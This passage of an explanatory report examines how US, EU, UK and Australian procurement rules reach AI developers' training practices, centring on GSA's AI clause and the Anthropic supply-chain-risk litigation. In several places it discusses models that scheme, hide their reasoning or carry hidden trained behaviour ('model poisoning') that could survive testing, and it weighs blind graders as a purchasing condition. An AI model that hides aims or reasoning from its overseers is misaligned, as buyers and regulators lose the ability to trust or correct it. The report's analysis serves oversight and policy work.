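The rules on custom work may also keep changes made for the government out of the commercial model. A version fine-tuned specifically for an agency is a "custom development" reserved for the government, and the contractor must normally delete its weights when the contract ends. A developer that instead improves its main model keeps the result and can sell it to everyone. This favours changing the main model when an improvement in accuracy takes little work, but a separate government version may still be the better choice for a practice that makes a model slower or less capable.

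### Objections, and what GSA changed

The June draft drew over 75 comments. The most common complaint about its bias terms was that they were vague. Critics at a listening session in July said the terms lacked objective standards, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Lawyers had already asked who would define an "ideological dogma" in the March draft, one of several questions listed in JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. The Business Software Alliance wanted the clause to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility.

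In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), the group objected more directly to the clause's reach into training. It asked GSA not to treat good-faith decisions about training data as violations, and to disclose its test methods. The worry is understandable because every developer filters its data, and one official could see the removal of a website full of fabricated news as quality control while another sees it as censorship.

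GSA gave industry much of what it asked for. It replaced "ensure" with "reasonable efforts", removed the contested vocabulary, dropped the list of forbidden training channels and narrowed the flow-down. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had called the June version unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights for anyone to use. But GSA kept the rule that its clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, and it strengthened its right to suspend.

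Some critics objected to the substance of the policy on civil rights and safety grounds. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". GSA's final clause moves away from the ideological language, but the order and OMB's memo remain in force. Civil liberties advocates quoted by MeriTalk argued that the March draft's requirements could weaken safeguards in commercial AI systems. Baker Botts saw a contradiction within the draft, because developers often make a model refuse questions it cannot answer reliably, and a vendor that removed those refusals might violate the duty of truthfulness.

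The bargaining left the government with less control over training than it had proposed in June. After public comment, the government dropped its most specific sentence about training methods.

### Enforcement so far

The final clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October 2026. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts, but the large catalogue of schedule contracts needs a separate update, called a refresh. GSA first planned to include the clause in Refresh 31 in the spring, and commentators later expected it in Refresh 32. According to Wiley's October alert, GSA now plans to include it in Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November 2026.

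After a refresh, GSA sends a mass modification to companies that already hold a contract. They have 60 days to accept it, according to the National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026). A company may decline, but GSA can then refuse to extend its contract. This gives GSA considerable power over firms that depend on federal sales, but less over a developer that earns only a small part of its revenue through the catalogue.

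The Defense Department has kept closer to the original order. Its contracting policy office sent acquisition leaders new guidance in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The guidance's model language for solicitations and contracts still uses both principles, including neutrality. Contractors would have 15 business days to answer a written notice about an apparently noncompliant output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials can also ask about training where the use and risk justify it, and can tailor the language to each purchase. A developer selling the same model to both agencies may therefore face a neutrality term from the Pentagon and only an accuracy term from GSA.

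No agency appears to have publicly terminated a contract for breach of the principles. But the clause and the Pentagon's templates are only weeks old, so this is little evidence of how strictly officials will apply them.

### Whether developers changed their training

Developers published tests of political bias in the months after the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. A grading model scored the answers on five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias, partly because few conversations are about politics.

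Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political sides, for example for an essay in favour of a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model judged whether the two answers showed equal depth and willingness to help. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and xAI's Grok 4 at 96%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

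These tests resemble the paired prompts that OMB mentioned a month later as an example of a vendor's bias evaluation. They show that developers can measure the disposition the government wants, but each company designed its own test and graded it with its own model. The results also aren't evidence that the order changed anyone's training. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to explain much of the improvement. Anthropic said it had rewarded traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, well before the order.

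Both companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to avoid offending half of their customers. To credit the order, one would want to see a dated change in training data, rewards or rater instructions, and some sign that federal terms prompted it. A rising score is not enough, since a developer might have made the same change for its private customers. M-26-04 and the GSA clause also set no passing score, so a developer scoring 66% could not tell from either text whether it had to retrain.

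## Defense contracts and the dispute over Anthropic's trained restrictions

GSA's March draft would have barred vendors from using their own policies to decide what a model refuses. Three days before GSA released it, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had excluded Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in a dispute over much the same question. The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results, and one held that building restrictions into a model through training can justify excluding its developer from defense work.

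### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In the summer of 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, without committing to spend any particular amount. It wanted the companies to develop AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for a range of military work. The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements were "other transactions" for prototypes, a type of deal that is largely exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The two sides can negotiate almost all the terms of such a deal, so they could add a condition on training without any change in regulations. The public descriptions of the four deals cover intended uses and contain no such condition.

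Most of what is public about Anthropic's agreement comes from the lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a two-year deal to integrate AI across the department. By then military users already had Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. So at least one frontier developer makes a separate government version.

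Restrictions on Claude come in three forms, and the dispute is hard to follow without separating them:

- Anthropic trains the model toward certain values, so the model itself may decline a request.
- Software around the commercial model watches for harmful activity and sometimes steps in. On Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.
- A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do. For the department's work this is purely a contract term, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

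The two restrictions that caused the dispute, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, were in the usage policy. If a military user had ignored them, Claude would presumably have answered unless its training happened to make it decline. The policy already allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the solution. The government's lawyers still cited the episode repeatedly.

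### Two exceptions and a deadline

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Such a clause sets out the buyer's rights. It is neither an output condition nor a training-practice condition, because it lets an officer ask for anything lawful but does not require the model to answer.

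Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. His objection to surveillance was partly legal. An analyst might lawfully obtain location records, purchase histories and social media posts, and then ask Claude to merge them into profiles of everyone in a city. Each step could be legal under statutes Congress wrote before machines could do this easily, so a limit of "lawful uses" would not protect anyone.

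On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on 24 February he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

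### The exclusion

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out at agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred a manufacturer of army boots from using Claude to answer emails from civilian customers. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

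Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles of opposing domestic mass surveillance and keeping humans responsible for the use of force, and that the company would build technical safeguards. In a memo to staff obtained by the news site The Information, Amodei called the reported "safety layer" "safety theater". It is unclear from either man's account whether OpenAI's safeguards include trained refusals, which would be the closest comparison with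 Claude. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department's many other vendors never raised such concerns.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government's argument starts from control over military decisions. Officers who build a model into an operation need to know beforehand that it will do the work, and a vendor's exceptions make that uncertain even if nobody plans to use them. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get past one of its restrictions. The America First Policy Institute sided with the government in court. Writing for the institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

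On this view, the question was who decides, regardless of what the department intended. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

The government's lawyers also made an argument about training. They told Lin that Anthropic might alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", without the department's knowledge and whatever the contract said. They called this risk "model poisoning". It is much like a buyer's fear that a model is scheming, except that the hidden aim would be the developer's rather than the model's.

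Anthropic replied that it had hidden nothing. The department had used Claude since 2024 with these restrictions in place and had granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) called the department's later objection an "about-face". The company said it had expertise in how its models fail but none in how the military should fight. It also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

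That offer is important to Anthropic's case. Anthropic never disputed that a buyer that dislikes a restriction can stop buying. An exclusion also stops other contractors from using the product in their defense work and marks the supplier as a danger to national security.

### Two statutes

The two determinations were based on laws with similar but not identical definitions of a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued over both determinations on 9 March, in different courts.

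| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, enacted after a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" |
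| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information-technology products |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. Judge Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks. On that reading, a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary trying to subvert a system, even if it is stubborn.

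Michael had originally warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but the undisputed evidence was that it could not. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic has no access to it. The company can change Claude's behaviour only by training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. After Anthropic explained this, the government cited instead the risk that a future model might arrive already altered.

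Lin replied that many technology vendors could slip something unwanted into an update, so the risk was not specific to Anthropic, and that the department controlled when a new model went into service. She also noted that the government offered no evidence that its testing would miss such a change. Even so, a carefully trained hidden behaviour could well survive the tests. But that is a reason to distrust every developer's model, and the department had singled out Anthropic's.

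The procedure was also faulty. Under section 3252, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth repeated the required phrase but discussed none. Departmental rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The one in the record came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, and he finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Her decision left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means.

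### The Washington ruling: training as manipulation

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable the technology is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box".

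Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion. His central holding, as the National Law Review reports it, can be broken into steps:

1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate the design or operation of a product. It does not require an adversary.
2. Anthropic used training to embed restrictions that prevent Claude from performing certain tasks.
3. Embedding those restrictions manipulates Claude's design and operation, in the plain meaning of the word.
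4. The law is concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function. Why the supplier does it makes no difference.

A trained refusal can therefore count as a supply chain risk even if the developer disclosed it and acted in good faith. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. He distinguished her case because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility more clearly than "any person" and "manipulate" do.

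The holding fits awkwardly with the facts of the dispute, because the two exceptions that Anthropic refused to give up were contract terms, which were separate from the trained restrictions. Accepting "all lawful uses" would have removed those terms without changing the model's weights. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling, reports that the court cited the model's past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic later resolved them. It also reports that the government had dropped its claim about tampering after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

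This reasoning seems to apply to every frontier developer, because they all use post-training and so "manipulate" their products in the majority's sense. The limits have to come from the rest of the statute, which also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Those limits gave Anthropic little protection. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of each system that used Claude. It doubted that the label did more damage than an ordinary termination for the same stated reasons would have, and noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

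### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority had read the word "manipulate" in isolation. The phrase "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and courts often read a general phrase in that position as covering only things of the same kind. For example, a rental agreement that forbids a driver to scratch, dent or otherwise alter a car presumably does not forbid moving the seat. Henderson would likewise have limited "manipulate" to acts of deliberate subversion or deception.

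The text also gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, and a person can extract data without malice. The choice between the readings is close on the words alone, so the consequences are important. Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith.

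The National Law Review gives two ordinary examples. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and a developer that can push updates could "manipulate" an application. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks about a logistics firm that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection. The department has shown no sign of pursuing such cases, and it would have to make the other findings each time. But a supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon now has to consider the possibility.

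### Whether Anthropic was punished for speaking

The courts also disagreed about free speech. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

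The government argued that it would have acted even if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence, because the department would have seen the same risk. Its lawyers said it had tolerated years of public advocacy on AI safety and acted only when the company rejected the term.

Michael's memo made this difficult to accept. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was dealing with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had also attacked the company's ideology in the posts that announced the measures. Lin held that speech about the limits of military AI remains protected while the speaker is negotiating a contract, and she found that the measures were unlawful retaliation.

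The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found no causal connection between the speech and the harm. In its view, the department acted because the negotiations failed.

The dates somewhat support the majority. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term, although Amodei had by then published a long essay and given a newspaper interview on the subject. Lin's evidence is stronger for the wider measures. A failed negotiation can explain why the department would stop using Claude, but it hardly explains a ban at every federal agency or a boycott by companies with no military use for the model. The Washington case concerned only the narrower exclusion, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

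The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that a domestic company with substantial federal business was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The D.C. Circuit accepted a chance to respond afterwards, citing the urgency of a war with Iran that began within days of the dispute.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026). Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance.

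Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with California and the novelty of the questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

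The California victory has limited practical use for now, since the government needs only one valid statute to exclude Anthropic. The exclusion also affects other companies, because a standard clause in their contracts forbids using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". Nobody is sure how broadly that applies, for example whether it covers a defense contractor's payroll software if Claude is built into it. The National Law Review expects some firms to remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

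### When one buyer adds restraint and another removes it

Purchasing conditions meant to reduce scheming depend on the buyer wanting more restraint from a model, but the Pentagon used its position as a buyer to press for less. The structure of government purchasing does not favour either kind of pressure, and a developer could face both at once.

A civilian agency might require a model to stop and alert a person when it detects that it has exceeded its authorised scope. The developer trains this behaviour into its main model. A military unit then uses the same model in a cyber operation, and the model stops halfway to ask for confirmation. On Katsas's reading, the developer has manipulated the product's operation, even though the civilian contract required the behaviour. The department would still have to find the exclusion necessary, but the court has shown that it readily defers on that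 point.

Some safety practices are more exposed to this kind of dispute than others. Keeping the chain of thought away from graders doesn't reduce the tasks a model will perform, so officials would struggle to present it as a restriction on their work. Training a model to refuse, pause or report a concern is much more vulnerable, because the user sees the effect when it is most disruptive.

The penalties are also unequal. Under GSA's clause, a vendor risks suspension and capped removal costs. Exclusion by the Pentagon also cuts the developer off from other companies' defense contracts, which Anthropic estimated would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A developer that couldn't satisfy both would have good reason to comply with the Pentagon. If it did so only in a separate government version such as Claude Gov, the military would have the least restrained model.

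The power to exclude companies could also be used in favor of safety. If a developer's training choices can amount to manipulation whatever the motive, a future secretary could threaten to exclude a company whose methods teach models to hide their reasoning. That threat would be far stronger than anything in the current clauses, but it would depend entirely on who held the office.

For now the ruling gives developers little incentive to disclose the restrictions they train into models. Anthropic told the department in detail what it would not permit and why, but under the majority's reading this was no defence. A developer that trains in similar restrictions and says little about them runs the same legal risk only if someone notices. Under Henderson's reading, openness would protect the developer, because a restriction the buyer knows about can hardly be deceptive.

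## Model contract terms in the European Union, the United Kingdom and elsewhere

American agencies must put certain AI terms into their contracts, but those terms require little information about training. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) would require a supplier to give much more detail about how it made a system, but no public body has to use them. European law also has a well-developed rule on when a buyer may prefer one product to another because of how it was made.

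### From Amsterdam to a European template

In 2018 the City of Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithms from outside suppliers. *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (Prinsen and Naves, 2023) lists three things the city wanted: technical transparency, procedural transparency and explainability. Roughly, these mean knowing how an algorithm works, how its makers built it, and why it produced a particular result.

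The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in 2021. Drafters then consulted the Commission while preparing a European version of the Amsterdam terms. Naves (2023), in *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI*, explains that they started from the proposed Act and added articles from the Amsterdam terms. A network of public buyers supported by the Commission published the clauses on 29 September 2023, according to the Public Buyers Community's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The network updated them in March 2025 to match the Act as adopted. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for other AI, with a commentary on how to use them.

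The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. The Act sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, but IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that the EU's model clauses largely follow the high-risk requirements. The clauses are therefore written for a system with a specific intended purpose, which a frontier model doesn't have until someone applies it to a particular task.

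A ministry that buys a chat assistant for ordinary office tasks would normally start from the light version. The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, expected most AI purchases to do so when the clauses first appeared. He also pointed out that the 2023 light version had no default terms on quality management, conformity assessment, corrective action or audit. The version that buyers of frontier models were most likely to use therefore lacked the strictest terms on how a supplier works.

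The clauses are voluntary. The European Commission labels them a working document that does not reflect its official position, and leaves responsibility with whoever uses them. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* says the AI Act doesn't require them and suggests that even the light version may be more than many systems need. But once a supplier signs, the clauses bind it like any other contract terms, and can do so before the corresponding duties in the Act apply, since those duties phase in over time. The clauses don't cover payment or liability, so the main contract has to set most of the financial consequences of a breach.

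### Whom each article reaches

The clauses bind the "supplier", meaning whoever supplies the AI system to the public body. If a software company sells a city a tool that sorts benefit applications, and the tool sends each application to a frontier model over the internet, the supplier is the software company, not the model's developer. No article requires the supplier to pass its duties down to the developer. If the city buys directly from the developer, the clauses bind the developer.

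| Article | Main duty | When the developer is the supplier | When the supplier uses someone else's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (2) | Identify, reduce and test for risks | Reaches training choices, but the developer picks the remedy | Reaches the supplier's own design and safeguards |
| Data governance (3) | Manage the origin, labelling and quality of training data | Reaches the developer's training data | Reaches the data that the supplier or its subcontractors can access |
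| Documentation (4) | Describe how the supplier developed the system | Reaches the developer's training methods | Reaches the way the supplier used or modified the model |
| Explanation (14, optional) | Help the buyer explain individual decisions | Reaches code, data and development process | Reaches the supplier's reasons for choosing the model |
| Audit (20) | Provide information, interviews and access to premises | Reaches the developer's staff and offices | Stops at the supplier's staff and offices |

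The data article comes closest to a condition on training practice. It requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and for finding biases and gaps. The data must also be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. But according to a drafting note, the article presupposes full access to the data sets. A company that rents a model over the internet does not have full access to the model's training data.

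A developer bound by this article could still show its graders the chain of thought, because the article governs data sets. Human ratings of a model's answers are probably a data set, but it's much less clear that the text passed to an automated grader during reinforcement learning is one.

The documentation article is more useful for this purpose. Among other things, it requires the supplier to describe its development methods, its "training methodologies and techniques", the computing resources it used, and what it designed the system to optimise for. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning could hardly explain what the system optimises for without describing its rewards, and a buyer could reasonably ask what the graders read. A supplier that builds on another company's model must describe how it used, integrated or modified that model and on what licensing terms, but it doesn't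 have to find out how the other company trained the model.

Documenting a practice can also make it binding, although nothing obliges a developer to adopt it in the first place. Before delivery, the supplier must check that its development process is consistent with its technical documentation. If a developer has written in that documentation that no grader saw the chain of thought, but a grader was exposed to it by accident, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, a proper check should find the exposure. A careless check could put the developer in breach.

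The audit article would give a buyer a realistic way to follow this up. An auditor can demand information, interview staff and visit the supplier's premises once a year, and again after a substantial modification. The buyer may publish the conclusions, and a supplier that doesn't fix the defects in time is in default. The buyer pays for the auditor and reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds a breach. These audit rights go well beyond the monitoring terms in the American purchasing memos, because the auditor could question the engineers who set up the graders. An auditor working for a medium-sized city might still struggle to find one misconfigured grader in a frontier developer's training logs.

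By comparison, the risk article gives the supplier a lot of discretion. It covers foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or better information. The supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance and, if the buyer asks, in the buyer's environment. A developer that considered scheming a foreseeable risk could respond by changing how it trains the model, adding a monitor, or warning the buyer about the limits of its tests.

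The explanation article calls for the most detailed disclosure, including source code, data sets and the development process. It is meant to help people understand, for example, why an agency flagged their benefit application. The supplier must also let the buyer share this information with the people affected where necessary. Since the article is optional, a frontier developer would probably refuse it and offer less detailed explanations.

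An annex on security briefly covers risks within a model that someone else trained. Under it, the supplier should, where appropriate, guard against "model poisoning", which here means an attacker tampering with pre-trained components. In the Anthropic case, the US government's lawyers used the same phrase for changes that a developer might make on purpose. A small supplier has few ways to detect either kind of change.

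### Blank annexes and unknown uptake

Sanchez-Graells considers the clauses largely an empty shell. The article on accuracy and robustness, for instance, leaves the required levels to an annex that is blank. He expects most buyers to fill such gaps by citing a technical standard or accepting whatever the vendor proposes, which would make the buyer a "rule-taker". A few highly skilled buyers could write better terms, but they would have little need for a template. He would prefer an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

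His criticism applies especially to scheming. The template does not mention hidden aims or covert actions, so a buyer would have to choose its own tests and passing score. The criticism seems less fair to the documentation and audit articles, which a buyer could use largely as printed.

The clauses began as a pilot, and no public count appears to exist of the contracts that include them. No public body seems to have published an audit of a frontier developer carried out under them either, so it is impossible to tell whether they have affected how any developer trains its models.

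### What EU law lets a buyer ask about production

A public buyer in the EU can't attach whatever conditions it likes. Each condition must have a link to the subject matter of the contract, which means the goods, services or works that the buyer is purchasing. (American courts use a different test, the nexus between a presidential rule and efficient procurement.)

The leading case concerned coffee machines. The Dutch province of North Holland wanted a company to supply and maintain drinks machines under a contract worth an estimated €760,000. It required coffee and tea with the EKO label for organic products and the Max Havelaar label for fair trade, and offered extra points for other ingredients that carried them. The Commission sued the Netherlands. In its judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2012) found several faults in the tender but accepted much of what the province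 was trying to do:

- A buyer may specify organic farming, because it is a method of production. It must spell out the detailed requirements, though, and not simply demand a label.
- Fair trade concerns the terms on which a trader bought the coffee. It can't be a technical specification, but it can be a condition for performing the contract.
- Points for fair-trade ingredients had a sufficient link to the contract, since they concerned only the ingredients that the winner would supply. The province went wrong by naming the labels without listing the criteria behind them or accepting other proof.
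- The province could not require bidders to meet criteria of "sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business". It had worded this requirement generally, and the directive did not list it among the permitted tests of a bidder's ability.

The Court relied partly on an earlier case about electricity. A buyer may favour electricity from renewable sources, even though a lamp works the same way on power from a wind farm or a coal plant. The comparison is useful for AI because two models can also behave alike after very different training.

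EU legislators later wrote this principle into the 2014 procurement directive. Under Article 67, award criteria can concern the specific process of production even if that process does not affect the product's material substance. Article 70 applies the same test to the conditions for performing a contract. Technical specifications may also concern a production process if they are proportionate to the contract's value and objectives. The directive's preamble excludes requirements about a company's general corporate policy.

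### Blind graders under the EU rule

A well-drafted condition on blind graders could probably pass this test. Compare three versions:

1. "No automated grader used in reinforcement learning of the delivered model received its chain of thought." This concerns the process that produced the model being bought, so the link looks sound.
2. "The bidder never shows a chain of thought to automated graders when training any of its models." This is a general company policy and would probably fail.
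3. "The bidder takes a responsible approach to training." This is also general, and so vague that two reasonable bidders could read it differently.

The difference between the first two versions limits how far a European buyer can influence the wider market. If a city buys the same model as everyone else, a condition on that model benefits every customer. But a developer could also comply by training a separate government version. The city could not then demand that the developer treat its commercial model the same way, because the city is not buying that model. The electricity case supports this reading, because the Court rejected giving bidders points for renewable power they could supply beyond the buyer's own needs.

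In the EU, Article 67 also requires award criteria to come with specifications that let the buyer verify what bidders tell it, and the buyer must do so in case of doubt. If a ministry awarded ten points for an unsupported promise about graders, a losing developer could challenge the result. The audit article in the model clauses would not solve this problem by itself, because it binds only the supplier that has already won. The ministry would need evidence during the competition, perhaps a report by an independent auditor who had seen the training records.

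A rival might also object that the condition favours particular companies. EU rules restrict specifications that name a particular process and thereby favour or eliminate certain bidders. A developer that lets graders read its model's reasoning because it believes this makes the model safer would have a serious argument, given how unsettled the research is. The buyer could lower the risk of such a challenge by awarding points for fewer exposed training episodes instead of excluding bidders. Proportionality also matters, since a town that spends €50,000 on licences would find it hard to justify a specification that only a new training run could satisfy.

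### The proposed replacement for the directives

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace the three procurement directives of 2014. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* confirms that environmental and social considerations would still need a link to the subject matter of the contract.

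The proposal would give buyers somewhat more room to score training practices. Quality criteria would normally make up at least 30% of a bid's score, but buyers would choose the criteria and could still decide on price alone if they secured quality in another way. The proposal would also require buyers to consider security risks such as cyberattacks, espionage and dependence on foreign suppliers. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* describes the list of security interests as non-exhaustive, so a buyer might try to add the risk that a model deceives its users.

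The Act would also let buyers favour European suppliers and products in some circumstances. Separate "Buy European" rules are under discussion in the Cloud and AI Development Act, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Single Market*. Like the American preference for American AI, they don't concern training methods.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to negotiate the text, according to Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026). Loyens & Loeff expect the negotiations to be closely contested. The regulation would apply only two years after it entered into force, so buyers will have to work with the 2014 rules for some time.

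### The United Kingdom and Australia

Britain replaced most of its EU-derived purchasing rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. Under the Act, award criteria must still relate to the subject matter of the contract, which includes how a supplier produces the goods. Buyers must not specify a product's design or descriptive characteristics where they could appropriately specify performance or function. A British official who wanted to require blind graders would therefore need to explain why testing the finished model is not enough, for example because the model may recognise the test.

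The other British documents have less force. The government's procurement policy note on AI, first issued in March 2024, gives departments sample questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender or will use it to deliver the service. These are disclosure conditions and don't cover how the model was trained. The Society for Computers and Law, a professional body, has published sample AI clauses that bind only the parties that put them in a contract.

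The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with frontier developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. The memoranda describe plans to use AI in public services and to cooperate with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. A developer that cooperates may tell the institute a good deal about its models, but neither memorandum is legally binding, so the developer can stop without breaching a contract.

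Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also offers federal buyers model AI clauses. The clauses distinguish between a seller that uses AI while providing a service and an agency that buys an AI system. A consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot has no influence over how the chatbot's developer trained it, so terms for that case can at most control which tools the consultant uses and what data goes into them. Like the EU clauses, the Australian ones bind no one until an agency writes them into a contract, and there is no public evidence that they have changed how a frontier developer trains its models.

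## Legal limits on US purchasing conditions

A public buyer in the EU can ask how a supplier made a product if the question concerns the product it is buying. In the US, several bodies of law apply at once instead of a single test, and how strict they are depends on who imposes the condition and how much of the company's work it covers.

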